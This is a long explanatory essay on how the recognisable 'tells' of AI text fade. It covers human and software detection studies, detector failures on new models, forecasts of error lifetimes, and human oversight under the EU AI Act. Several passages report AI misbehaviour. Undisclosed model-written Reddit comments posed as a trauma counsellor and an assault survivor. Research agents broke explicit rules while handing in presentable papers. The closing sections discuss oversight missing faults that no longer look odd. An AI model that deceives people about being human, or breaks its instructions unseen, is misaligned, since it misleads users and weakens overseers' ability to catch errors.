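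To keep that game from becoming trivial, the researchers had players discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and discouraged interrogators from using the most obvious test, asking questions like what they had given the person for their last birthday. Outside a laboratory, a friend could ask such questions. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person was to have written them. Current methods failed to fool the acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

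Other formats give mixed results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups of four for three minutes and then tried to say who was human. People sometimes mistook models for humans there too, even though nobody knew how many machines were in the room. Speech seems to give more clues. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time.

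### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Everyone in a Turing test knows that a machine may be present, but people on the internet usually have no such warning. For several months up to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a field experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a language model had written them. Some claimed invented identities, including those of a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault.

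The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Many users were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. In a draft, they had reported that no forum user raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

That silence is weaker evidence than a Turing test score. Someone who suspected a comment could scroll past it, and the forum's rules discourage members from accusing each other of bad faith. The researchers also reviewed comments before posting them and could have caught the most obvious slips. But the comments were far longer than the few words a Turing test persona typically types, so readers had more text in which to notice something. Users could also have asked the accounts questions, though people in a Turing test do so because they have been told to be suspicious.

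## Finished texts judged by readers and by software

Most machine text reaches people as a finished article, essay or review, and they can't question its source. Readers who guess whether a person or a machine wrote such a text usually do little better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged written self-presentations and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news articles. They could not reliably distinguish human articles from those of six models, even models with as few as 7 billion parameters.

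Professionals don't necessarily do better with texts from their own field. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists a study in which eight spine surgeons could not tell which applicants' personal statements came from a model. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. They therefore mistook 36% of the human excerpts for machine writing, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

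### Readers who use the models every day

A few people are very good at the task, which these averages don't show. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave freelancers non-fiction articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half under the same headlines and at similar lengths.

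In the first batch, four people who didn't use language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used models for writing work flagged 93% of the machine articles and 3% of the human ones. These five had no training and weren't told which of their answers were wrong. Over five batches, their majority verdict was right for 299 of 300 articles, even though two batches contained text altered to avoid detection.

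Individually, the five were less dependable. The table gives the share of machine articles that each reader caught in the three unaltered batches, and the share of human articles that each wrongly flagged across all five:

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 90% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 2% |
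| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |

The group did so well because its members looked for different things. Reader 3 caught every article by Claude but then only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the experiment. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Reader 2 relied heavily on a mental list of overused words and had never used Claude, which overused different ones.

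The researchers found their first expert when one freelancer scored nearly perfectly, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. The later batches were new tests, so this selection can't explain the high scores, but five people are too few to show that frequent users are usually this good.

The five readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. One noticed that certain names kept coming up, and an Emily or a Sarah did appear in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The inexperienced readers were suspicious of any fancy word and of a neutral tone. They also expected machines to make more grammatical mistakes than people, but machines make fewer.

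Some of the experts' knowledge soon went out of date. In their summary of the cues, Russell and colleagues describe machine text as avoiding dashes, but within months the em dash was widely regarded as a sign of it.

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with the leading models of 2026. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets and nine languages, which supports the general finding. But the study first appeared in February 2025, so its texts also come from older models.

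In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, the political writer Richard Hanania informally tested newer models by asking his readers to pick out his own text from three, the other two written by Claude and ChatGPT. On one topic, about two thirds were right. On the other, 47% of 592 people were right and 38% chose Claude's text, compared with the 33% expected for each text from guessing. On the easier topic, people who had felt most confident beforehand were right 81% of the time and those with no confidence 48%, while regular readers did hardly better than anyone else. Confidence was a worse guide in Russell and colleagues' experiment, where inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 and experts at 4.4.

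### Suspicion and false accusations

Outside experiments, readers seldom find out whether they were right about a text's origin. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing AI text, and surveyed 74 students in Vermont. The students associated AI with neutrality and lack of emotion, the cue that had misled the inexperienced readers in 2025, whereas the editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language.

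Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often react to writing that seems wrong for its setting, whoever wrote it. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags. The study is good evidence of what makes people suspicious, but it doesn't measure how often they are right, because the researchers didn't check who had written the texts.

Dibia found something similar in 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of all the reviews, but in 35% (13 of 37) of those for books about generative AI. Readers of those books already had AI on their minds, though the books may also contain more machine text. Reviewers often used "AI-generated" just to mean shallow. Some had better evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Better models won't necessarily remove such evidence, because it doesn't depend on prose style.

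Even skilled readers would falsely accuse many people if machine text were uncommon. On average, each of the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study flagged 87% of machine articles and 5.6% of human ones. If machines wrote one essay in 20, about 55% of the essays such a reader flagged would be written by humans. Requiring a majority of five experts to agree would greatly reduce false accusations, but few teachers can have five experts read every essay.

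People whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may be more likely to have their writing mistaken for AI output. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a similar accusation. These individual reports don't show how common the problem is.

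In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The author was later cleared of misconduct.

### When a new model comes out

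Institutions that judge large numbers of texts increasingly use software. In June 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track, 18.4% of the total, after screening them with the commercial detector Pangram. The organisers requested evidence of substantial human work for 123 more.

A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on which models its makers have seen. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) uses 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT. The researchers had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each abstract. The models date from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model reduced the abstract to a list of points, then wrote a new abstract from the list.

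Nakajima and Mizuno built their detectors by training RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell original abstracts from rewritten ones. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of human abstracts, then tested the detector on papers not used in its training. Before training, they converted curly quotation marks, dashes and other special characters to plain ones in all the texts, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by spotting a character that never appeared in the journal's database.

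Detectors trained on text from the model version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. However, when a company releases a model, detector makers have text only from older ones, so Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors only on a vendor's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, these detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026.

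A detector's age matters much less than these jumps. A detector trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. One trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later. So a detector can work well for years and then become nearly useless after a single release.

Replacing old training data with new doesn't solve this, because people still use older models, and texts written with them stay in circulation. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

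The two collapses also appeared when the models rewrote abstracts under two other prompts, so they don't seem to be accidents of the set-up. With a threshold lenient enough to flag 5% of human abstracts, detectors trained on earlier versions caught 58% of GPT-5's rewrites and only 14% of Muse-Glimmer's. But the study covers one kind of text from one journal and leaves out Claude and Gemini, so it can't show how often such collapses happen elsewhere.

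### How vocabulary predicts the failures

To find out why detection carried over between some versions and not others, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each version used each word. They measured the distance between two versions by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

D(P‖M) = sum over all words of P(word) × log₂ [P(word) / M(word)]

P and Q are the two versions' word frequencies, and M is their average. The divergence is 0 if both versions use each word at the same rate and 1 if they share no words.

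Across the 253 possible pairs of versions, detection was worse where the vocabularies were further apart. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Time between releases explains little of this, since the correlation was still −0.79 after adjusting for it. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer also had the vocabularies furthest from those of their closest predecessors.

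The detectable patterns depended more on a model's generation than on the company that made it. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, which came out a few weeks later. A detector trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of the rewrites by the same company's GPT-5.4. This is consistent with Rudnicka and Juzek's finding that models of the same generation share a style in their use of very common words.

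A correlation can't prove that the detectors relied on vocabulary, but a second, cruder detector that considered only which words appeared in each sentence provides stronger evidence. When trained only on earlier versions, its score also fell sharply on the same two models, to 4.4% for GPT-5 and 1.8% for Muse-Glimmer. A journal could therefore measure at release how much the vocabulary of a new model's rewrites differs from that of earlier models, and retest its detector if the difference is large.

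### Many detectors or one

An institution might try to avoid these gaps by training on every version. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated two ways of doing so. One runs 23 detectors side by side, one per version, and flags a text if any of them does. The other trains a single detector on rewrites from all 23 versions. The table compares these with the simpler detectors and with Pangram:

| Detector | GPT-5 rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught | Human abstracts flagged |
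|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the vendor's earlier versions | 26.6% | 3.8% | 1% (set in advance) |
| Trained on the version itself | 100% | 97.4% | 1% (set in advance) |
| 23 detectors side by side | 100% | 98.6% | 11.9% |
| The same 23, with a stricter threshold for the whole group | 99.4% | 83.6% | 1.1% |
| One detector trained on all 23 | 95.8% | 66.2% | 0.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 93.5% | 20.2% | 0.02% |

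Running 23 detectors catches almost all machine-written text but wrongly flags 11.9% of human abstracts. If each detector independently flagged a random 1% of human texts, together they would flag 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. The real figure is lower because the detectors often flagged the same abstracts. In a track the size of the NeurIPS one, with about 970 papers, an 11.9% error rate would flag around 115 even if people had written them all.

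The single detector rarely flagged a human abstract, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites despite having trained on some. It still missed 38% after training on all the available rewrites, so a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the misses. Part of the reason may be that Muse-Glimmer changed the abstracts less. By an automated measure of meaning, the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5 stayed closest to the originals, and the single detector missed those two versions most often.

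### What Pangram catches and misses

Pangram's makers have evidently prioritized avoiding false accusations. Version 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human-written *PNAS* abstracts, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.11%. Even at that upper limit, it would wrongly flag only about one paper in a track like the NeurIPS position paper track, if it flags human-written position papers at a similar rate.

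In exchange, Pangram missed about a third of the rewrites that Nakajima and Mizuno submitted, even with the label "AI-assisted" counted as a success. The share missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer and had no clear relation to a model's age. GPT-5 was hard for detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models but easy for Pangram, whose makers had had a year to collect GPT-5's text. The share missed also varied by field, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

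Pangram retired this version on 30 September 2026. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, tested its successor, Pangram 4.1, on public collections of essays, news, fiction, reviews and other writing. It caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should have had almost no machine text. However, it caught only 71% of machine texts in languages other than English.

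These results don't settle whether the new version would catch Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A model contributes more to a text it writes from scratch than to an abstract whose content came from a person. Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on human texts that a model had rewritten, because Pangram's definition of AI editing differs from the one used in their test collections.

### Traces that no reader would notice

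A detector can identify machine text even when no single feature would make a reader suspicious. Suppose that 500 words each appear in 10% of a model's articles and 5% of human ones, independently of each other. Each word is weak evidence on its own, with a likelihood ratio of only 2. But the average machine article would contain 50 of the words and the average human article 25, so flagging every article with at least 38 would catch about 97% of the machine articles and under 1% of the human ones. A reader couldn't keep even this simple count. Real words aren't independent, so a real detector would need more words or more distinctive ones.

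Nakajima and Mizuno's study shows that a reader may have little evidence that a model rewrote a text. Two people compared 80 rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick with the originals and noted recurring changes. GPT-5 added em dashes in 13 of its 40 rewrites and hyphens in 30, and Maverick used "we" less often in 28 of its 40. The raters also noticed extra textbook background and closing claims about a study's importance. Most of these changes are visible only next to the original, which an editor doesn't have. Yet the detector trained on GPT-5 caught nearly all of that model's rewrites.

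Other traces lie in a text's narrative choices rather than its wording. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, call AI style "increasingly fleeting" and studied storytelling instead. They derived a prompt from each of 10,272 published human stories and had five models write stories of about 5,000 words from those prompts. A classifier that used only narrative choices, such as the order of events, scored 93.2 out of 100 at separating human from machine stories, on a measure that gives both groups equal weight. The machine stories explained their themes too much and tended to have tidy plots with a single thread. Human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices.

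A careful reader could notice an over-explained theme, so some of these traces could become tells. Russell and colleagues suggest that narrative habits may last longer than verbal ones because changing them means rebuilding the story. That is plausible, but they trained and tested on the same five models, so they don't yet know what happens with a new one. Classifiers that read the full text also scored higher, up to 99.9, so software could still detect these stories easily even though well-known tells had faded.

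General-purpose models have also become good detectors. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged who had written the prose with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 with 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. In the larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon caught as much fully machine-written text as Pangram 4.1 and wrongly flagged one human document. So Granta's method was premature in May 2026 but would have been reasonable by November.

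Unlike most detectors, these models can name features that a person could check. They associated OpenAI's models with a missing comma before "and" in lists, Claude with spaces around dashes, and Gemini with mixed curly and straight quotation marks. A trace that only software had picked up can become a tell once somebody describes it. But the reason a model gives may not have decided its verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was human-written because it mentioned a date before 2022. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

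The models' knowledge of each other also lagged behind new releases. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It named the exact model for about half of the texts from the three oldest models tested, but for none of those from the 24 released in 2026. Fable 5.2 identified the Chinese company Moonshot as the source of 93% of texts by its model Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6. But it attributed at least 89% of texts by the next release, K3, to Claude, perhaps because Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's output.

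## How long each tell lasted

The table below gives dates for the tells covered so far. A first fix counts even if it needed a special prompt. A tell counts as gone from default output once its rate there is no higher than the human rate.

| Tell | First described | First fix | Gone from default output | What removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to nonsense like Lacker's | July 2020 | July 2020, by prompt | November 2022 (29 months) | Post-training |
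| Answers to Hofstadter and Bender's questions | June 2022 | June 2022, by prompt | November 2022 (almost 6 months) | Post-training |
| Answers to nonsense in technical language | By May 2026 | No clear date | Still present, September 2026 | Post-training, in some models |
| Slips in short sums | 2020 | 2020, partly, by solved examples | 2024 (about 4 years) | Better base models |
| Slips in long multiplication | 2020 | 2024, partly, by written reasoning | June 2026, best models only (about 6 years) | Reasoning, calculators |
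| Miscounted letters | 2024 | No clear date | Still present, January 2026 | Reasoning, in part |
| Stock answers to altered puzzles | May 2024 | No clear date | Similar errors in 2026 | Nothing yet |
| "Delve" | March 2024 | 2024, large drop in a new model | No recent test | New models, authors' edits |
| Em dashes, OpenAI | October 2024 | November 2025, by instruction | March 2026 (17 months) | Probably training |
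| Em dashes, Anthropic | October 2024 | Early 2026, by instruction | September 2026 (24 months) | Probably training |
| "Not X but Y" | No clear date | 2026, by instruction | Still present, October 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Goblins | March 2026 | April 2026, by instruction | No published count | Unknown |
| Chatbot manner in live conversation | 2023 | 2023, by persona prompt | Still present in 2025 tests | Instructions only |

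How long nonsense questions lasted as a tell depends heavily on the end point chosen. By the loosest standard, the tell ended in the month Lacker described it, because *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* already linked to Cammarata's prompt. ChatGPT made the prompt unnecessary 29 months later. Hofstadter and Bender's questions lasted less than six months, but they were published two years after Lacker's and the same release ended both tells, so the shorter time doesn't mean they were easier. If technical nonsense counts as the same tell, it still worked after more than six years.

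The best-dated failure of this kind is in image generation. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five scenes, one of them an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. A scene counted if at least one of ten attempts got every detail right. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports no correct scenes in June 2022, one in September 2022, two in January 2024, three in December 2024 (by his own count) and all five in June 2025. So the failure lasted three months, 30 months or three years, depending on whether it ended with the first correct scene, the third or the fifth.

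The result also depends on who grades the pictures. Alexander declared victory in September 2022, when he counted three correct scenes, but professional data labellers who looked at the same pictures accepted only one.

### Errors, habits and instructions

Errors of ability tend to end when developers find a new method, but harder versions of the same error usually persist. Post-training as an assistant fixed the errors with sporgles and morgles but not the one with "fiduciary intensity". Written reasoning removed most multiplication errors, but chatbots kept giving stock answers to altered puzzles. How long an error lasts therefore depends partly on how it is defined. "Models get sums wrong" can stay true for many years if the sums keep getting longer, even after the tell has stopped being useful in conversation.

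A developer can change a habit much faster. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes a test in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put the same 900 English questions to different models without adding any instructions. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.4 em dashes per reply, and its successor, Fable 5.2, averaged about one per 20 replies. The new replies were also 43% shorter, but that explains very little of the drop, since the rate per word still fell by almost 99%. Anthropic hasn't said what change in training caused the drop.

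That was a single release, but it came on 9 November 2026, about 25 months after the first known complaint about ChatGPT's dashes. Most of a habit's lifetime may therefore pass before a company decides to act, or manages to. The table dates the end of the habit at Anthropic to September because Claude Opus 5.5 had already dropped the dash by then. Graphite's figures for that model describe default output, because every model got one fixed prompt, with no request to imitate people or suppress known tells (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*).

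Losing the dash didn't make Fable 5.2 sound more natural. Artificial Analysis's comparison gave it an estimated 25% chance of being rated more natural than the earlier version. It had become more direct, rising from the 60th to the 86th percentile among the models tested, and less dense with information, falling from the 100th to the 55th. For readers used to the old Claude, the clipped replies may have replaced the dash as a tell.

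Instructions work immediately on both errors and habits, but only for people who use them, and sometimes only when given in the right place. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* warned that OpenAI's November 2025 fix might not work if users made the request in a conversation instead of in their custom instructions. That fix did not change OpenAI's default output, from which the dash disappeared some time between the 13th and 17th months.

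Against an operator who wants a model to pass as human, a tell may be useless from the start.

### Why there is no half-life

The average of these intervals, about two or three years, is not a reliable estimate of how long a typical tell lasts. Only six of the 13 rows have an end date for default output, and those six aren't independent. One product release ended two of them, and another two concern the em dash.

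The average would also leave out every tell that has survived. Statisticians call such lifetimes censored: the final length is unknown, but it must be at least as long as the time observed so far. Suppose that researchers have followed five tells. Three disappeared after 6, 18 and 30 months, and two are still present after 24 and 72 months. The three that ended lasted 18 months on average. If every tell has the same chance of disappearing each month, the standard estimate uses all five:

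mean lifetime = total months observed / number of tells that ended

= (6 + 18 + 30 + 24 + 72) / 3 = 50 months

Leaving out the tells that still persist cuts the estimated mean lifetime to about a third. If tells disappear at a constant rate, the half-life, the time by which half of them would be gone, is about 0.69 times the mean, so including the surviving tells raises it from 12 months to 35. Because only three tells have disappeared, the estimate is imprecise, and a 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from under two years to about 20 years.

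The assumption that a tell is equally likely to disappear in any month is also doubtful. Tells disappear abruptly when companies release new models, and a habit that has become embarrassing is probably more likely to go than one nobody has noticed.

The table favors tells that people remember, which are the ones somebody named, and naming a tell lets developers target it. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it advertised "fewer gratuitous emoji", according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). In Druck's study, the most famous tells weakened while the total number hardly changed. A list of famous tells may therefore make tells in general look shorter-lived than they are.

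The record is also biased in the other direction, because a habit that lasts for only one release may disappear before anyone describes it. The turnover between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests that this is common, though chance explains some of the turnover. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

### Alexander's forecast and Marcus's reply

Alexander's bet was part of a broader forecast. In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published a list of mistakes by GPT-2. That August, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, by Marcus and Davis, listed mistakes by its successor, GPT-3. In one example, somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

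In June 2022 Alexander, in *My Bet*, reran some of these examples on a newer version of GPT-3. It passed five to seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them, and scored 4.5 out of 6 on those the original GPT-3 had failed. For the GPT-2 examples, he also tried similar questions to check that OpenAI hadn't just inserted the published answers. He concluded that the next model corrected each failure Marcus found "within a year or two". He expected the same with image models, predicting that DALL-E 3, a larger but otherwise similar successor to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, would solve the problems people were complaining about.

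Marcus agreed that the examples had improved, but argued in his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that the general problems behind them remained because the models still had no working picture of the physical and social world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of new failures within a day if given access to GPT-4. Alexander turned the bet down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected Marcus and Davis to succeed.

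Alexander and Marcus disagreed less about the next model than about how far the improvements would go. Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old. He gave a 60% chance that human-level AI would need a further paradigm shift, and Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, gave 90%. Marcus also gave an 80% chance that the solution would have to include symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and stored facts of older AI programs.

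Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, found a flaw in Alexander's retest. He had used only questions that the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. They ran 80 of their original examples on the newer version, including the ones GPT-3 had got right in 2020:

| Version | Tests | Correct | Wrong | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
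| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A difference of five points on samples of this size could easily be chance. Some answers had got worse. One question was how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join. The 2020 version's answer was seven, which is correct, but the 2022 version's was five.

Random variation alone can make a retest of old failures look like progress. If a model has a 45% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked, and someone retests it on only the questions it got wrong, it will get about 45% of them right without having improved. The effect is smaller with real questions because they differ in difficulty, but it still means that a tell may persist after a few well-known examples of it stop working.

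The strict score may understate how much this tell weakened, though. Davis and Marcus found that the newer version was much less likely to give absurd answers or wander off the subject. In 2020, GPT-3 had gone from stirring lemonade with a cigarette to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. That is much stronger evidence of a machine than a slightly bad suggestion about how to store a jigsaw puzzle, which a person might also make. Errors can therefore become less useful for identifying machines while they are still common.

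### Who was right?

Alexander was right that the published examples would mostly stop working, but he expected image models to improve sooner than they did. DALL-E 3 drew only two of his five scenes correctly in January 2024, and he won the bet with a different model in the bet's final month.

His explanation has held up less well. The full title of *My Bet* credits size with solving these failures, but the newer GPT-3 had also been through post-training, so his retest couldn't show which of the two was responsible. Later errors disappeared largely because of post-training, written reasoning and tools. Arena also credited training, not size, for the rejection of nonsense.

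Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, asks whether every larger GPT will avoid the blunders of the one before, which is the strictest form of the forecast. The frogs are a small counterexample. Claude Opus 5's sharp drop on BullshitBench after Opus 4.8 is a better one, though these are another company's models and nobody outside Anthropic knows how their sizes compare.

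Marcus was right that fixing an example doesn't fix every question like it. In 2024 chatbots were still adding cabbages that the question hadn't mentioned, and in 2026 they were still telling people to walk to the car wash. After the picture bet ended, Marcus conceded in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won, but objected that a developer can train a model on any prompt that has been public for years. He asked the winning model for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had found a harder prompt that it also failed.

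But Marcus also wrote in 2022 that progress so far was "zero qualitative change", and he expected pure language models to remain basically unreliable. That looks much too pessimistic now. By 2025, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting got nearly all long multiplications right, which memorised examples can't explain. Kreitner and colleagues couldn't rule out that OpenAI's system used a calculator internally. If it did, Marcus could claim to have been partly right, since a language model that passes arithmetic to a conventional program is close to the kind of hybrid he recommended. His newest prediction, that clear failures in composing pictures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, has a year left to run.

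### Predicting the life of a new tell

Forecasters have found the direction of change easier to predict than its date. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 people answered *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), and their community prediction was 90% yes. The answer was no. They correctly predicted that the models would eventually succeed, but their timing was off by more than a year, partly because the grader was strict.

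The probabilities below are rough judgments based on the cases above, for a tell that somebody names publicly for the first time at the end of 2026:

| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody soon finds a prompt that largely hides it in at least one leading model | 85% |
| If it is an error, leading models handle the published examples by default within one year | 50% |
| The same, within three years | 90% |
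| When those examples stop working, a harder version still catches at least one leading model | 85% |
| If it is a habit that is easy to count, at least one leading company's default output falls to the human rate within 18 months | 70% |
| The same, for all leading companies | 30% |

The one-year figure, 70%, is the least certain. Lacker's questions and the picture prompts took more than two years, but companies now release models more often and have more ways to correct them. The figure would be too high for a habit like "not X but Y", which a model can reword in dozens of ways, and too low for a single word or punctuation mark that a company has publicly promised to remove.

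Forecasters can help most by deciding in advance which models to test, at which reasoning setting, with how many new examples, and who will mark the answers. Otherwise, two people could watch the same model answer the same questions and disagree by years about when the tell ended.

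## Human oversight that relies on noticing anomalies

Someone supervising an AI system might notice that a machine is speaking, that its answer is wrong, or that it is acting against instructions. When GPT-3 answered that a quoit has three bonks, a reader could tell both that a machine had written the reply and that it was wrong. With newer models, a supervisor can often tell that a machine produced the work but not whether the work is correct. A report full of em dashes can be correct, and a program written by a known coding agent can look fine but be faulty.

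An agent can also break its instructions and still hand in presentable work. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to get reviews from AI tools and how long the paper could be. Someone reading the finished paper could notice only that it broke the length limit. Finding the other breaches requires a record of what the agent did.

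Recognising a machine by its behaviour matters most to people who haven't been told they are dealing with one, such as the Reddit users who argued with undisclosed AI accounts. A supervisor normally knows already, so fading tells weaken supervision only if the oddities that reveal errors are fading too.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, relies heavily on human overseers noticing problems. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits and monitor them "in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

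Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily remove it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of anomalies that overseers must detect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle such a requirement. A company could have trained staff, a clear display and a stop button and still not know how many errors its overseers miss.

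The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. The check applies to every match, whether or not it looks odd. If each person independently accepted half of the false matches, a quarter would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because both people are likely to be fooled by the same faces.

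Article 14 does not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification. Other high-risk systems follow in 2028.

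### Faults that stop looking odd

One reason to worry is that developers find problems through user complaints and low scores from human raters, so training focuses on visible faults. Hidden faults attract fewer complaints and may last longer. After a few rounds of training, most of the remaining faults could be hard to notice.

Suppose that 100 of a model's 10,000 outputs are faulty, that 60% of the faulty ones look odd, and that reviewers notice 80% of those. A better model makes half as many faults, but only 10% of them look odd:

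| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 100 | 50 |
| Faulty outputs that look odd | 60 | 5 |
| Faults caught | 48 | 4 |
| Faults missed | 52 | 46 |

In general:

missed = faults × (1 − share that look odd × share of those noticed)

Fewer faults get through with the better model, but halving the number of faults cut the number missed by only 12%, because review now catches 8% of faults instead of 48%. If the better model had made 57 or more faults, review would have missed more of them than before. Reviewers could also easily overestimate the improvement. Their catches fall from 48 to 4, so the model seems 12 times as reliable when it is only twice as reliable.

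These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how the share of odd-looking faults changes from one model generation to the next. The closest evidence is Davis and Marcus's retest of GPT-3, in which absurd answers became much rarer while the share of wrong answers hardly changed.

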